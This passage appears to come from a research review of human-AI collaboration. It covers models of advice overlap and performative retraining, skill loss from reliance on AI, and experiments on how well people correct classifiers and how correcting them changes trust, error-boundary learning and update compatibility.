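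Such low trust protects people from double-counting, because someone who discounts the system also discounts the evidence they would have counted twice. In the follow-up's model, a weak system harms a person who ignores the overlap completely only if λ is above 1 − β/2, where β is the weight they give the system as a fraction of the proper weight. This threshold is 50% with full trust and about 86% with the trust that Kong and colleagues measured. But in their simulation, correcting the low trust would have gained the workers about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, though almost nothing with Llama. The assumption of full trust therefore fails in this data, while the assumption of correlation neglect remains largely untested because there was too little overlap to show how well the workers allowed for it.

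Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as a system improves, because the system draws new cues at random from the same pool. This is doubtful for a system that learns from corrections. Its new information comes from the people it advises, so the overlap should grow. The system improves, but its advice becomes less useful to those people, and they become more likely to mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. The paper recommends training systems to predict what people miss, but training on people's overrides teaches the system what they already know.

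### Retraining on decisions the system influenced

Neither the person nor the system learns in these Bayesian models, but the system does in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024). A company releases a model, staff make decisions with the help of its recommendations, and the company trains the next model on those decisions because finding the true answers would cost too much. "Performative" means that the model's predictions change the data used to train later models.

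The theory depends on one curve, which plots the quality of people's decisions against the quality of the model. Sühr and colleagues assume at first that the next model will be exactly as good as the decisions it learns from. In the 100-question example, the system would then fall from 80 to 78 if it learned from the person who scored 78, and rise to 84 if it learned from the person who scored 84.

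A stable point is a level of quality at which people neither improve nor worsen the model's recommendations, so retraining changes nothing. If people always improve the recommendations, quality rises with each new model until it reaches a stable point, and if people always worsen them, quality falls until it reaches one. The curve may have several stable points, some of them poor. The company can't tell which one it has reached, because at any stable point the model matches the staff's decisions perfectly, whether those decisions are good or bad.

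To estimate part of this curve, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people in the UK and analysed the results of 1,289. Each participant had three minutes to solve each of ten knapsack problems, in which they had to pick the most valuable set of items from 18 without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers scored each answer by its value as a percentage of the highest possible value. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

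Participants scored 90.9% without recommendations, 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest. Those with the weakest model outscored it by more than 17 points, but those with the strongest outscored it by only about half a point, which could easily be chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company could start with the weakest model and, by retraining on people's decisions, reach a stable point of about 92%. Bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% had no measurable effect on people working without recommendations.

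The group with the weakest model also shows that one condition can be met without the other. Its members' decisions were far better than the model's output, so they would have made good training labels. But the members did no better than people working alone, and perhaps slightly worse, though that difference too could be due to chance.

The 92% figure is uncertain because the strongest model scored 92%, and the experiment can't show what would happen with a better one. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, people still improved on the strongest model, and there was no stable point in the range they tested. The experiment also never ran the loop of training models on people's decisions. All six models learned from optimal solutions, which a company in this position wouldn't have. Models trained on people's decisions would probably share some of people's mistakes, and people might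 find those harder to spot.

The assumption of perfect learning also matters. If a retrained model loses some of the quality of its labels, people have to add more than it loses in each round, or the system gets worse even though they improve on every recommendation. The task was also unusually easy to check, because the screen showed the value of the participant's selection next to that of the recommendation. Doctors comparing their diagnosis with a system's have no such number. Even with both values on the screen, participants sometimes submitted a selection worth less than the recommendation. When they departed from a recommendation, they were more likely to do this if the model was better.

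Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a similar loop and is more optimistic about strong influence. In the model, the average label is α times a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the system, plus β times the system's current prediction. Suppose doctors' ratings of how severe a condition is are 30% their own view and 70% the system's prediction. If they would give a patient 20 on their own but the system predicts 10, they give 13. The retrained system predicts 13, so the next rating is 15.1, and the one after that is 16.6. The gap between the prediction and 20 shrinks by 30% each round, to about 3% of its original size after ten rounds. When influence is so strong that predictions would diverge, Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make them converge, though to a rescaled version of the signal.

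But the system in this example converges on what the doctors think, including any mistakes they share. The result also requires the doctors to keep making their own judgments. If every doctor repeats the system's prediction, retraining has no stable signal to learn from and doesn't change the system.

### Learning for oneself after the AI fails

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem, known as Rogers' paradox, in 1988. In his simulations, people can either find out for themselves how to cope with a changing world, which takes effort and sometimes fails, or copy someone else, which takes less effort. As more people copy, fewer notice when the world has changed, and the copied knowledge goes out of date. Copying spreads until it works no better than learning alone, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody could copy.

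Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system that learns from everyone. They simulated 1,000 people in a world with a 1% chance of changing at each step. Learning alone succeeds about 63% of the time, after accounting for the penalty it carries in the model. Asking the AI carries no penalty, and the AI's chance of being right equals the share of people who were right at the end of the previous step. The paradox returned, as the population's long-run score was about 0.58 with or without the AI.

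When people could override the AI, they asked it first and tried to learn alone if its answer failed. This raised the population's long-run score. If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person's own attempt succeeds 63% of the time, at least one of them works about 84% of the time. The AI then learned from a better-informed population and improved too. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly. Blocking access to the AI whenever it was likely to do worse than learning alone greatly reduced people's reliance on it but did not raise the score. In these simulations, the gain therefore depended on people seeing the AI's answer and rejecting it when it failed.

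Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI updates. Beyond a certain frequency, more updates made little difference, but long gaps between updates lowered the score, especially in a fast-changing world. A company that retrains its system on staff overrides only every few months could therefore lose much of the overrides' value if conditions change between updates.

The benefit of overriding depends on people being able to tell at once whether the AI's answer worked, a strong assumption that Collins and colleagues state in a supplement. In practice, this requires immediate, effortless feedback on outcomes, which radiologists rarely get about the warnings they dismiss. Without it, people may not know when to start learning for themselves. The simulation also has only one right answer for everyone, so it leaves out disagreements about values or circumstances.

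### When reliance weakens skill

Overriding works in these simulations only because people can still learn alone. In another version, Collins and colleagues cut a person's chance of learning alone by a tenth each time they learned from the AI, so ten uses lower it from 63% to about 22%. The population scored lower than it did without this reduction, and the AI became worse too because it learns from the population. When people could also learn from human teachers, who cost more but didn't harm their skills, they gradually turned to the teachers and the score stayed high. In another simulation, withdrawing the AI after a time let the population recover.

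The penalty is a harsh assumption because practice never restores the lost skill. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill grows with practice and fades without it, and people delegate more whenever the AI appears to do better than they do. They end up either highly skilled and no longer delegating, or delegating everything and losing the skill. With the paper's default settings, someone as good as the AI keeps improving if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and eventually loses the skill if they start above that. A better AI makes losing the skill more likely, though it can raise performance for a long time before the loss shows.

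Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find a similar split in a whole population, where people copy whichever way of working seems to work better. They also find that widespread adoption of AI is hard to reverse. If unaided work at full skill is worth 1, the basic benefit of AI has to rise to about 0.93 before most people adopt it. It then has to fall to about 0.33 before they go back, because their unaided work has become worth much less. These figures come from chosen parameter values, and neither paper fitted its model to measured losses of skill. Both also hold the AI's ability fixed, so they can't show what happens to a system that depends on its users' corrections as those users lose their skill.

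A more reliable system also gives people less practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) assumes that workers learn in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the AI's reliability, so they learn most when it works half the time. At 99% reliability, they learn at about 4% of that rate. If this is right, people who improve a system by correcting it also reduce their own chances to learn. But this is one of several assumptions the paper considers. Another is that workers learn simply from exposure to the AI, in which case greater reliability need not slow their learning.

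A system could also choose to teach. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) imagine an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor should order, while the doctor interprets the results. In their example, three tests deserve weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor overrates the first test so much that the algorithm gets the best immediate result by leaving it out. The average squared error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 when the doctor orders all three.

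Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. From the second patient on, the error is zero with all three tests but stays at 0.09 without the first, which the doctor never learns to read. Over three patients, the errors add up to 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 without the first, so including the first test lowers the total error from the third patient on. This takes longer if the doctor learns more slowly, and the early patients bear the consequences of the doctor's mistakes.

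The main analysis assumes that the algorithm has access to the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and the doctor's learning rate. It also assumes that the doctor's beliefs about a test approach the truth with repeated use, which in practice would require reliable feedback on outcomes. Because the algorithm has the true weights from the start, it has nothing to learn from the doctor.

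## Experiments on how well people correct a system

Researchers can use formal models to calculate how accurate people's corrections must be, but they need experiments to measure how accurate the corrections are. They usually pick a task with known answers, let people correct a classifier, and then test it on cases that were not used in the corrections. Two such experiments, published in 2015 and 2019, had contrasting results.

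### Correcting a classifier's reasons

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into folders (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). Their approach, explanatory debugging, was a forerunner of explanatory interactive learning.

EluciDebug listed every word its classifier used, with bars for how strongly the word counted towards each folder. Users could add a word, delete one, or drag a bar up or down. The classifier, a simple type called naive Bayes, estimates how likely a word is to appear in a folder as

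(count of the word in the folder + p) / (count of all words in the folder + sum of p over the vocabulary)

Normally p is 1 for every word, so that a word missing from the training messages doesn't get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up raises p, as if the user had added copies of the word to the folder. Suppose a hockey folder and a baseball folder each contain 100 words from a vocabulary of 50, and "Stanley" (as in hockey's Stanley Cup) appears twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 3/150 for hockey and 1/150 for baseball, so one appearance of the word triples the odds that a new message is about hockey. If the user raises p to 10 for hockey, the word's hockey probability becomes 12/159, and one appearance multiplies the odds by about 11. Without the correction, the classifier would need more messages about the Stanley Cup to give the word the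 same weight.

The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They started with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball, plus 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table gives accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

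| | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with explanations ended up with a better classifier from about a quarter as many labels. But the labels-only version never used more than ten words at a time, while people with explanations added an average of 34.5 words to theirs. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained all the classifiers without this limit, the labels-only group had the better ones because it had provided so many more labels. Its classifiers were never better after the same number of actions, but it completed about 182 actions in the half hour, compared with about 108 for the other group. Explanations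 therefore seem most useful when there are few messages to label or little time to label them.

The explanation group did better on the test of understanding mainly by recognising words that the classifier used but that had no obvious link to the topic. But they had a list of the classifier's words in front of them during the test, and the other group didn't, which makes the result less convincing. Across both groups, people who understood their classifier better tended to have a more accurate one, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

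### How a sensible fix can do harm

Four years later, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found no benefit from a similar kind of correction. Their 25 participants were students and researchers who had studied machine learning or built models themselves. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative. The program showed the participant 56 of the classifier's most informative words one at a time, with some examples of each word in use and the F1 score the classifier would get with and without it on another 100 reviews. The participant kept or deleted the word, and the program retrained the classifier before showing the next one.

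Participants deleted about half of the words. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to calculate the displayed scores, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews not used in the process. The fall was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of the gain that participants had seen on their screens.

This is overfitting, and it can happen even when each decision is reasonable given what the user sees on the screen. Suppose that deleting a word makes no difference to the classifier's accuracy in general but changes its verdict on four of the 100 reviews, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or cause one. About 31% of the time, at least three of the four will be fixes, and accuracy on the 100 reviews will rise by two points or more. The user deletes the word if accuracy rises and keeps it if accuracy falls. Over a long series of such decisions, the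 user accepts deletions that helped on those 100 reviews only by chance, so the classifier fits them better but does no better on new ones. A deletion that makes the classifier worse in general can also be accepted because it happens to raise accuracy on the 100.

Participants' own sense of how positive or negative a word is influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did. That didn't help the classifier either, perhaps because a word's general tone is a poor guide to its use in film reviews. For example, "Oscar" is neutral in itself but can be high praise in a review.

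Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with film reviews, tweets and emails, using three kinds of classifier. The simulated users followed the score, the tone of the words or a mixture of both, and none of these strategies improved the classifiers on average. Their changes helped slightly when there were 500 examples to train and tune the classifier, but made it worse when there were 5,000.

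This may partly explain the contrast with EluciDebug, which started from ten messages. A hockey fan can think of many useful words that don't appear in five messages about hockey, but most of those words probably do appear in a training set of thousands of messages. EluciDebug's users also added words, changed their weights and supplied new labels, while Wu's participants could only keep or delete words. Kulesza and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a classifier, whereas Wu and colleagues compared a corrected classifier with the original. Wu and colleagues also criticise EluciDebug for not setting aside data for the feedback it gives users, which makes overfitting hard to detect.

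Even without a score to improve, users can overfit by repeating what the system has shown them. For example, if three of five hockey messages happen to mention Tuesday, the program may list "Tuesday" as a hockey word. A user who finds this plausible, since some matches are on Tuesdays, may drag the word's bar up. The program then counts the same three messages twice, because it treats the user's change as new knowledge. Asking users for relevant words before they see the program's list can help prevent this. Wu and colleagues suggest treating users' choices as uncertain evidence instead of as commands.

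### Whether the order of mistakes matters

Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who first saw a system get things right relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while those who first saw its errors underrated it. If people who correct explanations react the same way, the order in which a system presents cases could spoil their feedback. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, objected that Nourani's participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct anything. They ran two experiments, with 713 people in total, that were closer to how people use explanatory interactive learning.

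Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In one experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a control group saw them spread evenly. In all three groups, participants' final boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the correct area.

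Seeing most of the errors early did seem to make people slightly more independent of the system. When the face was hard to see and the system's box was wrong, these people's corrected boxes overlapped the system's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped the system's box by about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face.

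The other experiment tested whether people carry their expectations from one version of a system to the next. The 354 participants first checked a system that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. After a five-second pause for a supposed update, they all checked the same photographs from a system that was right 60% of the time. Their boxes covered 78% of the correct area whichever version they had checked first.

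These results suggest that order matters little, at least when people correct boxes in pictures. The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more. In the single-session experiment, coverage was 88% for easy faces and 62% for difficult ones. It was also lower when the system's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), so feedback was worse when it was most needed. Pesenti and colleagues did not train a real classifier, so it remains unclear how much a system would learn from corrections of this quality.

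### Too many cases at once

A security guard may have to watch several video streams at once, with only a moment to correct a system's interpretation of each. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, simulated this with pictures of cats and dogs. Their 18 volunteers taught classifiers to tell the two apart, with one, three, six or nine pictures on the screen and a few seconds to label them all. Once a classifier had enough examples, it filled in its own guess for each new picture. Any guess the volunteer left unchanged went into the training data as a confirmed label.

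Volunteers' labels were fairly accurate with one or three pictures, less accurate with six and least accurate with nine. As the number of pictures rose, the classifiers also fell further behind simulated ones that received only correct labels. Under time pressure, a person may leave a guess unchanged because they never got to it, and the classifier then trains on its own wrong guesses as though someone had checked them.

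In another version, the program displayed only the pictures whose classification was uncertain, about 62% of the total. The classifiers' guesses were right for 85% of the hidden pictures and 64% of the displayed ones, so the program was mostly hiding pictures that needed no correction. With six or nine pictures, selective display produced better classifiers than displaying everything. With one or three, it made little difference and may have been slightly worse, since people had time to label every picture. The sample was small, and at each level volunteers used the selective version second, so practice may explain some of the benefit.

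### Seeing what the learner has understood

People who teach a robot by example often don't know what it has learned so far, so they can't tell which example it needs next. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a remedy in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. Before the teacher gave each answer, the robot indicated what it expected the answer to be.

In an online experiment, Huang and colleagues had 87 people teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The learner considered 1,024 possible sorting rules and, after each example, raised the probability of those that fitted it. Participants first taught it without feedback. In the next round, the learner showed its prediction by moving to a bin before the participant's object went into the right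 one. The experiment tested three kinds of learner.

| Learner's starting point | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of its understanding |
|---|---|---|
| No preference among the rules | No difference | More accurate |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | Improved | No clear change |
| No information about shape | Got worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

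Teachers whose learner preferred the nearest bin could see it getting the outer ring wrong, so they gave more examples from there and it learned the shape rule better. Teachers whose learner had no information about shape saw similar errors and also gave more outer-ring examples, but no number of examples could teach it that rule. It got worse, probably because the extra examples pushed it towards other wrong rules. The feedback did help these teachers realise that the learner had a limitation they couldn't correct. Practice may have contributed to the results, because the round with feedback always came second, but it wouldn't easily explain why one learner improved and another got worse.

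Huang and colleagues then tried the idea on a real robot that started with a preference for the nearest bin. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted, but the researchers didn't explain this to the 17 students who taught it. Nine worked out that the gaze was related to what the robot had learned, and their teaching improved. The others thought the robot was nodding or watching where the object came from, and their teaching didn't improve.

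Seeing how people correct a guess about one object reveals little about how they correct a more complicated skill. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that displays everything it has learned and lets people correct it without reading code. Users wear a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual players to the room around them, and act out a football tactic while explaining it. For example, a user might draw a defender to one side and receive the ball, then pass if the defender follows or shoot if the defender goes after a teammate. Users explain the tactic because their movements alone wouldn't show that the choice depends on the defender.

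An AI model that processes both images and language turns the recording into a program. The system shows the program as a diagram of decisions and performs the tactic while narrating it. If something is wrong, the user corrects it by explaining and demonstrating again. Kim and colleagues report that 20 non-programmers refined the programs to match what they intended and found the system easy to use. The study judged success by each person's own intention, so it is not evidence that the tactics were good.

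### Reviewers swayed by false alerts

People can correct a system only if they notice that it is wrong, and even trained reviewers can miss its errors. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that people take at home and universities use in admissions. Software flags possible cheating, and human proctors check the video before deciding. One detector looks for typing patterns that suggest a test-taker is copying text instead of composing an answer.

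The researchers took old exam sessions with no cheating, attached made-up copying alerts to specific moments, and gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors normally scored above 90% on accuracy checks, but they upheld half of the false alerts. Their usual scores could easily hide this problem, because a reviewer who follows every alert looks accurate as long as the alerts are usually right.

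The team then changed the proctors' instructions but not the software. The new instructions described alerts as preliminary, stated that the decision was the proctor's, and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. The estimated rejection rate for made-up alerts rose from 50% to 71%, and the rate for genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%.

The overall effect depends on how common false alerts are. If all the genuine alerts were correct, the new instructions prevented 21 errors per 100 false alerts and caused four per 100 correct ones, so they would reduce total errors if more than 16% of alerts were false. The exam company may prefer the new instructions even if they increase total errors, because a false accusation can make someone lose a university place. The researchers tested the old and new instructions one after the other, which makes the comparison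 weaker than a randomised one.

Lee is more broadly concerned about what happens when such decisions become training data. If a detector had been trained on the proctors' decisions, half of the made-up alerts would have been labeled as confirmed cheating under the old instructions, and 29% under the new ones. The team didn't retrain a detector to measure the effect.

A person's correct decision can still train a system badly if the form has the wrong question on it. In another of Lee's examples, software detects headphones and prompts the proctor to decide whether to flag the session. The test-taker is wearing a hearing aid, which looks like headphones but is allowed, so the proctor answers no. If that answer is fed back to the detector, it counts as a detection error, even though the detector found the kind of object it was meant to find. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection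 was correct and whether there was a violation. This wouldn't reveal every reason for an override, but it would stop a rule about hearing aids from changing how the software recognises objects.

### Short tasks and known answers

Except for the Duolingo proctors, the participants in these experiments knew that their job was to teach or correct a system, and most had half an hour or less to do it. One participant in Kulesza's labels-only group said, "That was a long 30 minutes." People using a product have other things to do and may not bother to correct it at all. Motivation could also change how people use the information a system shows them. Wu and colleagues suspect that their participants might have paid more attention to the scores if the classifier had been their own.

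Testing people against known answers also limits which tasks an experiment can use. Tegen and colleagues chose cats and dogs so that volunteers wouldn't need expertise, and almost everyone agrees on which is which. Specialists, however, may disagree about an X-ray. When people sort their own email, the right answer is whatever they want, which can change over time, so a test against fixed answers would count a change of mind as a mistake.

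The short tasks also ended the learning loop early. Pesenti's participants waited for an update that never happened, Tegen's classifiers started from nothing in every session, and Huang's participants understood that the robot had been reset between rounds. A bad correction therefore had little time to affect what the system did next and how the person responded. Over months of use, people might notice the damage and repair it, or they might get used to the altered system and stop correcting it.

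## Experiments on how correcting a system changes what users think of it

Correcting a system can change a user's opinion of it as well as the system itself. A user who comes to underrate the system will override it when it is right and may teach it mistakes, while one who overrates it will let its errors through.

Psychologists had found that people trust a team leader more when the leader considers their input, and less when the leader ignores it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan expected something similar with software. They had 153 people review three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes that supposedly marked the faces an AI system had found. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and added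 a 45-second pause between rounds for the supposed update. The other group only marked each result right or wrong, and believed the answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

The researchers had prepared every box in advance. All participants saw 18 errors in 90 photographs, but the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and reported less trust in it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, rising accuracy did not noticeably reduce this effect.

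Those who fixed boxes also believed that the system was learning from them, so the two groups differed in two ways. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They held the face detector at 80% accuracy in every round and compared four groups totaling 107 people. Two groups fixed boxes and two only marked results right or wrong. In each pair, only one group heard the false claim that the system was updating.

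| What participants reported | Fixing boxes, compared with marking right or wrong | Believing in updates, compared with not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | Lower, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050) | No significant difference |
| How the system changed over the rounds | Significantly more negative | No significant difference |
| Trust in the system | No significant difference | No significant difference |

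The paper's abstract nevertheless states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 results but not the new experiment, in which the system never improved and feedback had no significant effect on trust.

The new experiment is not an independent check on the old one either, because two of its four groups consist of participants from 2020. The false claim may also have been too weak to have much effect. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, people who had heard the claim answered 4.7 on average on a seven-point scale, only slightly above neutral.

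### When there is no single right correction

Honeycutt and colleagues then tried a less clear-cut kind of correction. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that counted most towards each label. The researchers had sabotaged it slightly, so that "hardware", for example, counted towards history. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages in each of three rounds. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels, and a third also edited the highlighted words. The researchers falsely told both feedback groups that the classifier was learning from them. With only two subjects to choose from, correcting a label takes no more work than marking it wrong, so the people who edited words are the closest match to those who fixed boxes.

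Among 144 online workers, the three groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy. All three thought it was getting better, although its accuracy never changed. The researchers repeated the experiment with 94 students from a university computing department, varying the order of the passages, and found the same pattern. People who gave no feedback also thought the classifier was improving, so correcting it can't have been the cause.

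Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how objective the correction is. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so fixing a box means correcting an obvious mistake. There is no single right list of five words, so editing the list may feel more like adapting the system to one's own way of thinking. This would fit earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly.

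But the text classifier also gave reasons for its answers and the face detector didn't, which the researchers acknowledge could also explain the results. They never compared the two kinds of task in a single experiment. Finding a borderline effect in one experiment and no significant effect in another doesn't establish that the effect differs between the tasks.

### Whether correcting an error makes it memorable

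The researchers' explanation for the 2020 result is that people remember the errors they correct. Fixing a wrong box takes more time and effort than agreeing with a correct one, so people may remember the session mainly for its mistakes. The later face experiment gives this some support, because fixing boxes made people more negative about how the system had changed, while believing that it was learning made no detectable difference.

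Neither paper tested anyone's memory, however. People may also have rated the system lower because fixing boxes is tedious, a possibility that Honeycutt and colleagues raised in 2020. Something else must have contributed too, because estimates of the face detector's accuracy fell over the rounds even among people who fixed nothing.

If the memory explanation is right, it could account for the text results without invoking subjectivity. The classifier highlighted five words whether its label was correct or not, so people who edited the lists could also spend effort on labels it got right. Researchers could test the explanation by asking participants afterwards which errors they remember, or by giving them equally laborious work on correct answers.

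### What simulated updates can show

Pretending to update a system makes it easier to separate the effect of correcting it from the effect of improving it. If the system really learned, the people who corrected it would end up using a different system from everyone else, and researchers couldn't easily tell which effect those people were reacting to. Because the face detector stayed the same, all the groups saw the same results, so the quality of the system can't explain a difference between them.

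Simulated updates also prevent people from seeing a mistake disappear because they corrected it, which could matter a great deal. Someone who draws a box around a face in profile, and then sees the system find the next such face, may well trust it more. When accuracy was fixed at 80%, participants' corrections had no effect on it. Even when accuracy rose in the 2020 experiment, the improvement did not depend on which errors a participant had fixed. Simulated updates also cannot show how people react when their own bad corrections make a system worse.

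The results are therefore most relevant to systems that change too slowly for users to notice, such as one that a company retrains every few months. Even for these systems, the comparison is imperfect because participants had to correct every error they found, while most people using a product can ignore errors.

### Learning where a system fails

To know which outputs to override, a person needs some idea of the system's error boundary, not just a general level of trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that maps each input to whether the system's output is correct. In practice, a user might learn this boundary as a rule of thumb, such as "it gets older patients with high blood pressure wrong".

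To study how people learn such rules, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players inspect objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, the player either accepts Marvin's verdict or presses a button that works out the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, while pressing the button earns nothing, so accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so they can do well only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

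Marvin was wrong only about small circles, and one player learned this gradually. The player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and losing money. Later the player learned to override it on the blue ones, then got a red one wrong. The player began treating all small circles alike only after that error, and made few mistakes from about the 45th round on.

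Players did better when a single combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two. They generally did worse when the objects had more features. They also struggled when Marvin's errors followed the pattern inconsistently. When he was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, players made the best choice only about half the time and hardly improved with practice. Accepting his verdict on the objects outside the pattern would still have earned an average of one cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but an occasional loss of 16 cents could easily hide this small gain.

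These players had unusually good conditions for learning because they got an answer after every round and had a button that was never wrong. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

Consistent errors are better than scattered ones for a person working with a system, because the person can learn to expect them, but scattered errors in a person's labels do less harm to a system learning from those labels.

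### Updates that break a mental model

What a user has learned about a system's errors may stop being true when the system changes. Suppose a lung specialist uses a classifier to help read 100 X-rays, 80 from the X-ray department and 20 from a portable bedside machine. The classifier is right on all 80 department X-rays and wrong on all 20 bedside ones. The specialist has noticed this, so they accept its answers on the department X-rays and read the bedside ones themselves. They get 15 of those right, which brings the total to 95.

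An update then raises the classifier's accuracy from 80 to 88. It is now right on 18 of the bedside X-rays but wrong on ten of the department ones. If the specialist keeps reading the bedside X-rays themselves and accepting the classifier's answers on the rest, they gain nothing from the improvement and accept ten wrong answers. The joint score falls to 85. A different update could reach the same accuracy by fixing eight of the bedside errors and changing nothing else.

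| | Classifier alone | Previously correct answers that stay correct | Classifier with specialist, old habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | – | 95 |
| Update that adds new errors | 88 | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 85 |
| Update that adds none | 88 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 95 |

The third column shows update compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training. Designers can raise the penalty to make the system more compatible, though this often lowers accuracy somewhat.

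In the example, the specialist can't fully recover by abandoning the old habit either. If the ten new errors follow no pattern, a specialist who accepts every answer scores 88, which is better than 85 but well below 95.

The problem is likely to recur in systems that learn from their users. The specialist overrides the classifier only on bedside X-rays, so retraining on those corrections should help most on the cases where the specialist already ignores its answer. Any new errors on department X-rays would be in cases the specialist no longer checks. The experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, in which a supposed update did no harm, doesn't rule this out, because its participants examined every photograph whichever version they had.

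### Teaching by example

People could avoid some of this harm if they saw examples of what an update had changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people and an agent that actually changed in response to corrections. The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it and replaced the moves they disagreed with. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched all their corrections so far.

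These updates often failed to help. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the grid where the person made the corrections, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 grids.

The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the grid they had just corrected, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most contrasting grid correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the grid they had just corrected. People who saw the corrected grid again were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that grid, and they felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent.

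Solomon and colleagues used the true scoring rule to find the most contrasting grid, but a system that had such a rule could reject bad updates without asking anyone. A more realistic version would show people cases where the old and new systems disagree and let them judge which is right. The lung specialist would then see the ten department X-rays that the system got wrong because of the update, as well as the 18 bedside ones that it now got right.

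### Discounting misplaced confidence

Many systems display a confidence score with each answer, which could show users when to defer without their having to learn an error boundary. But these scores are often too high, so people need to learn how far to trust them. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn this over 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They were told immediately afterwards whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

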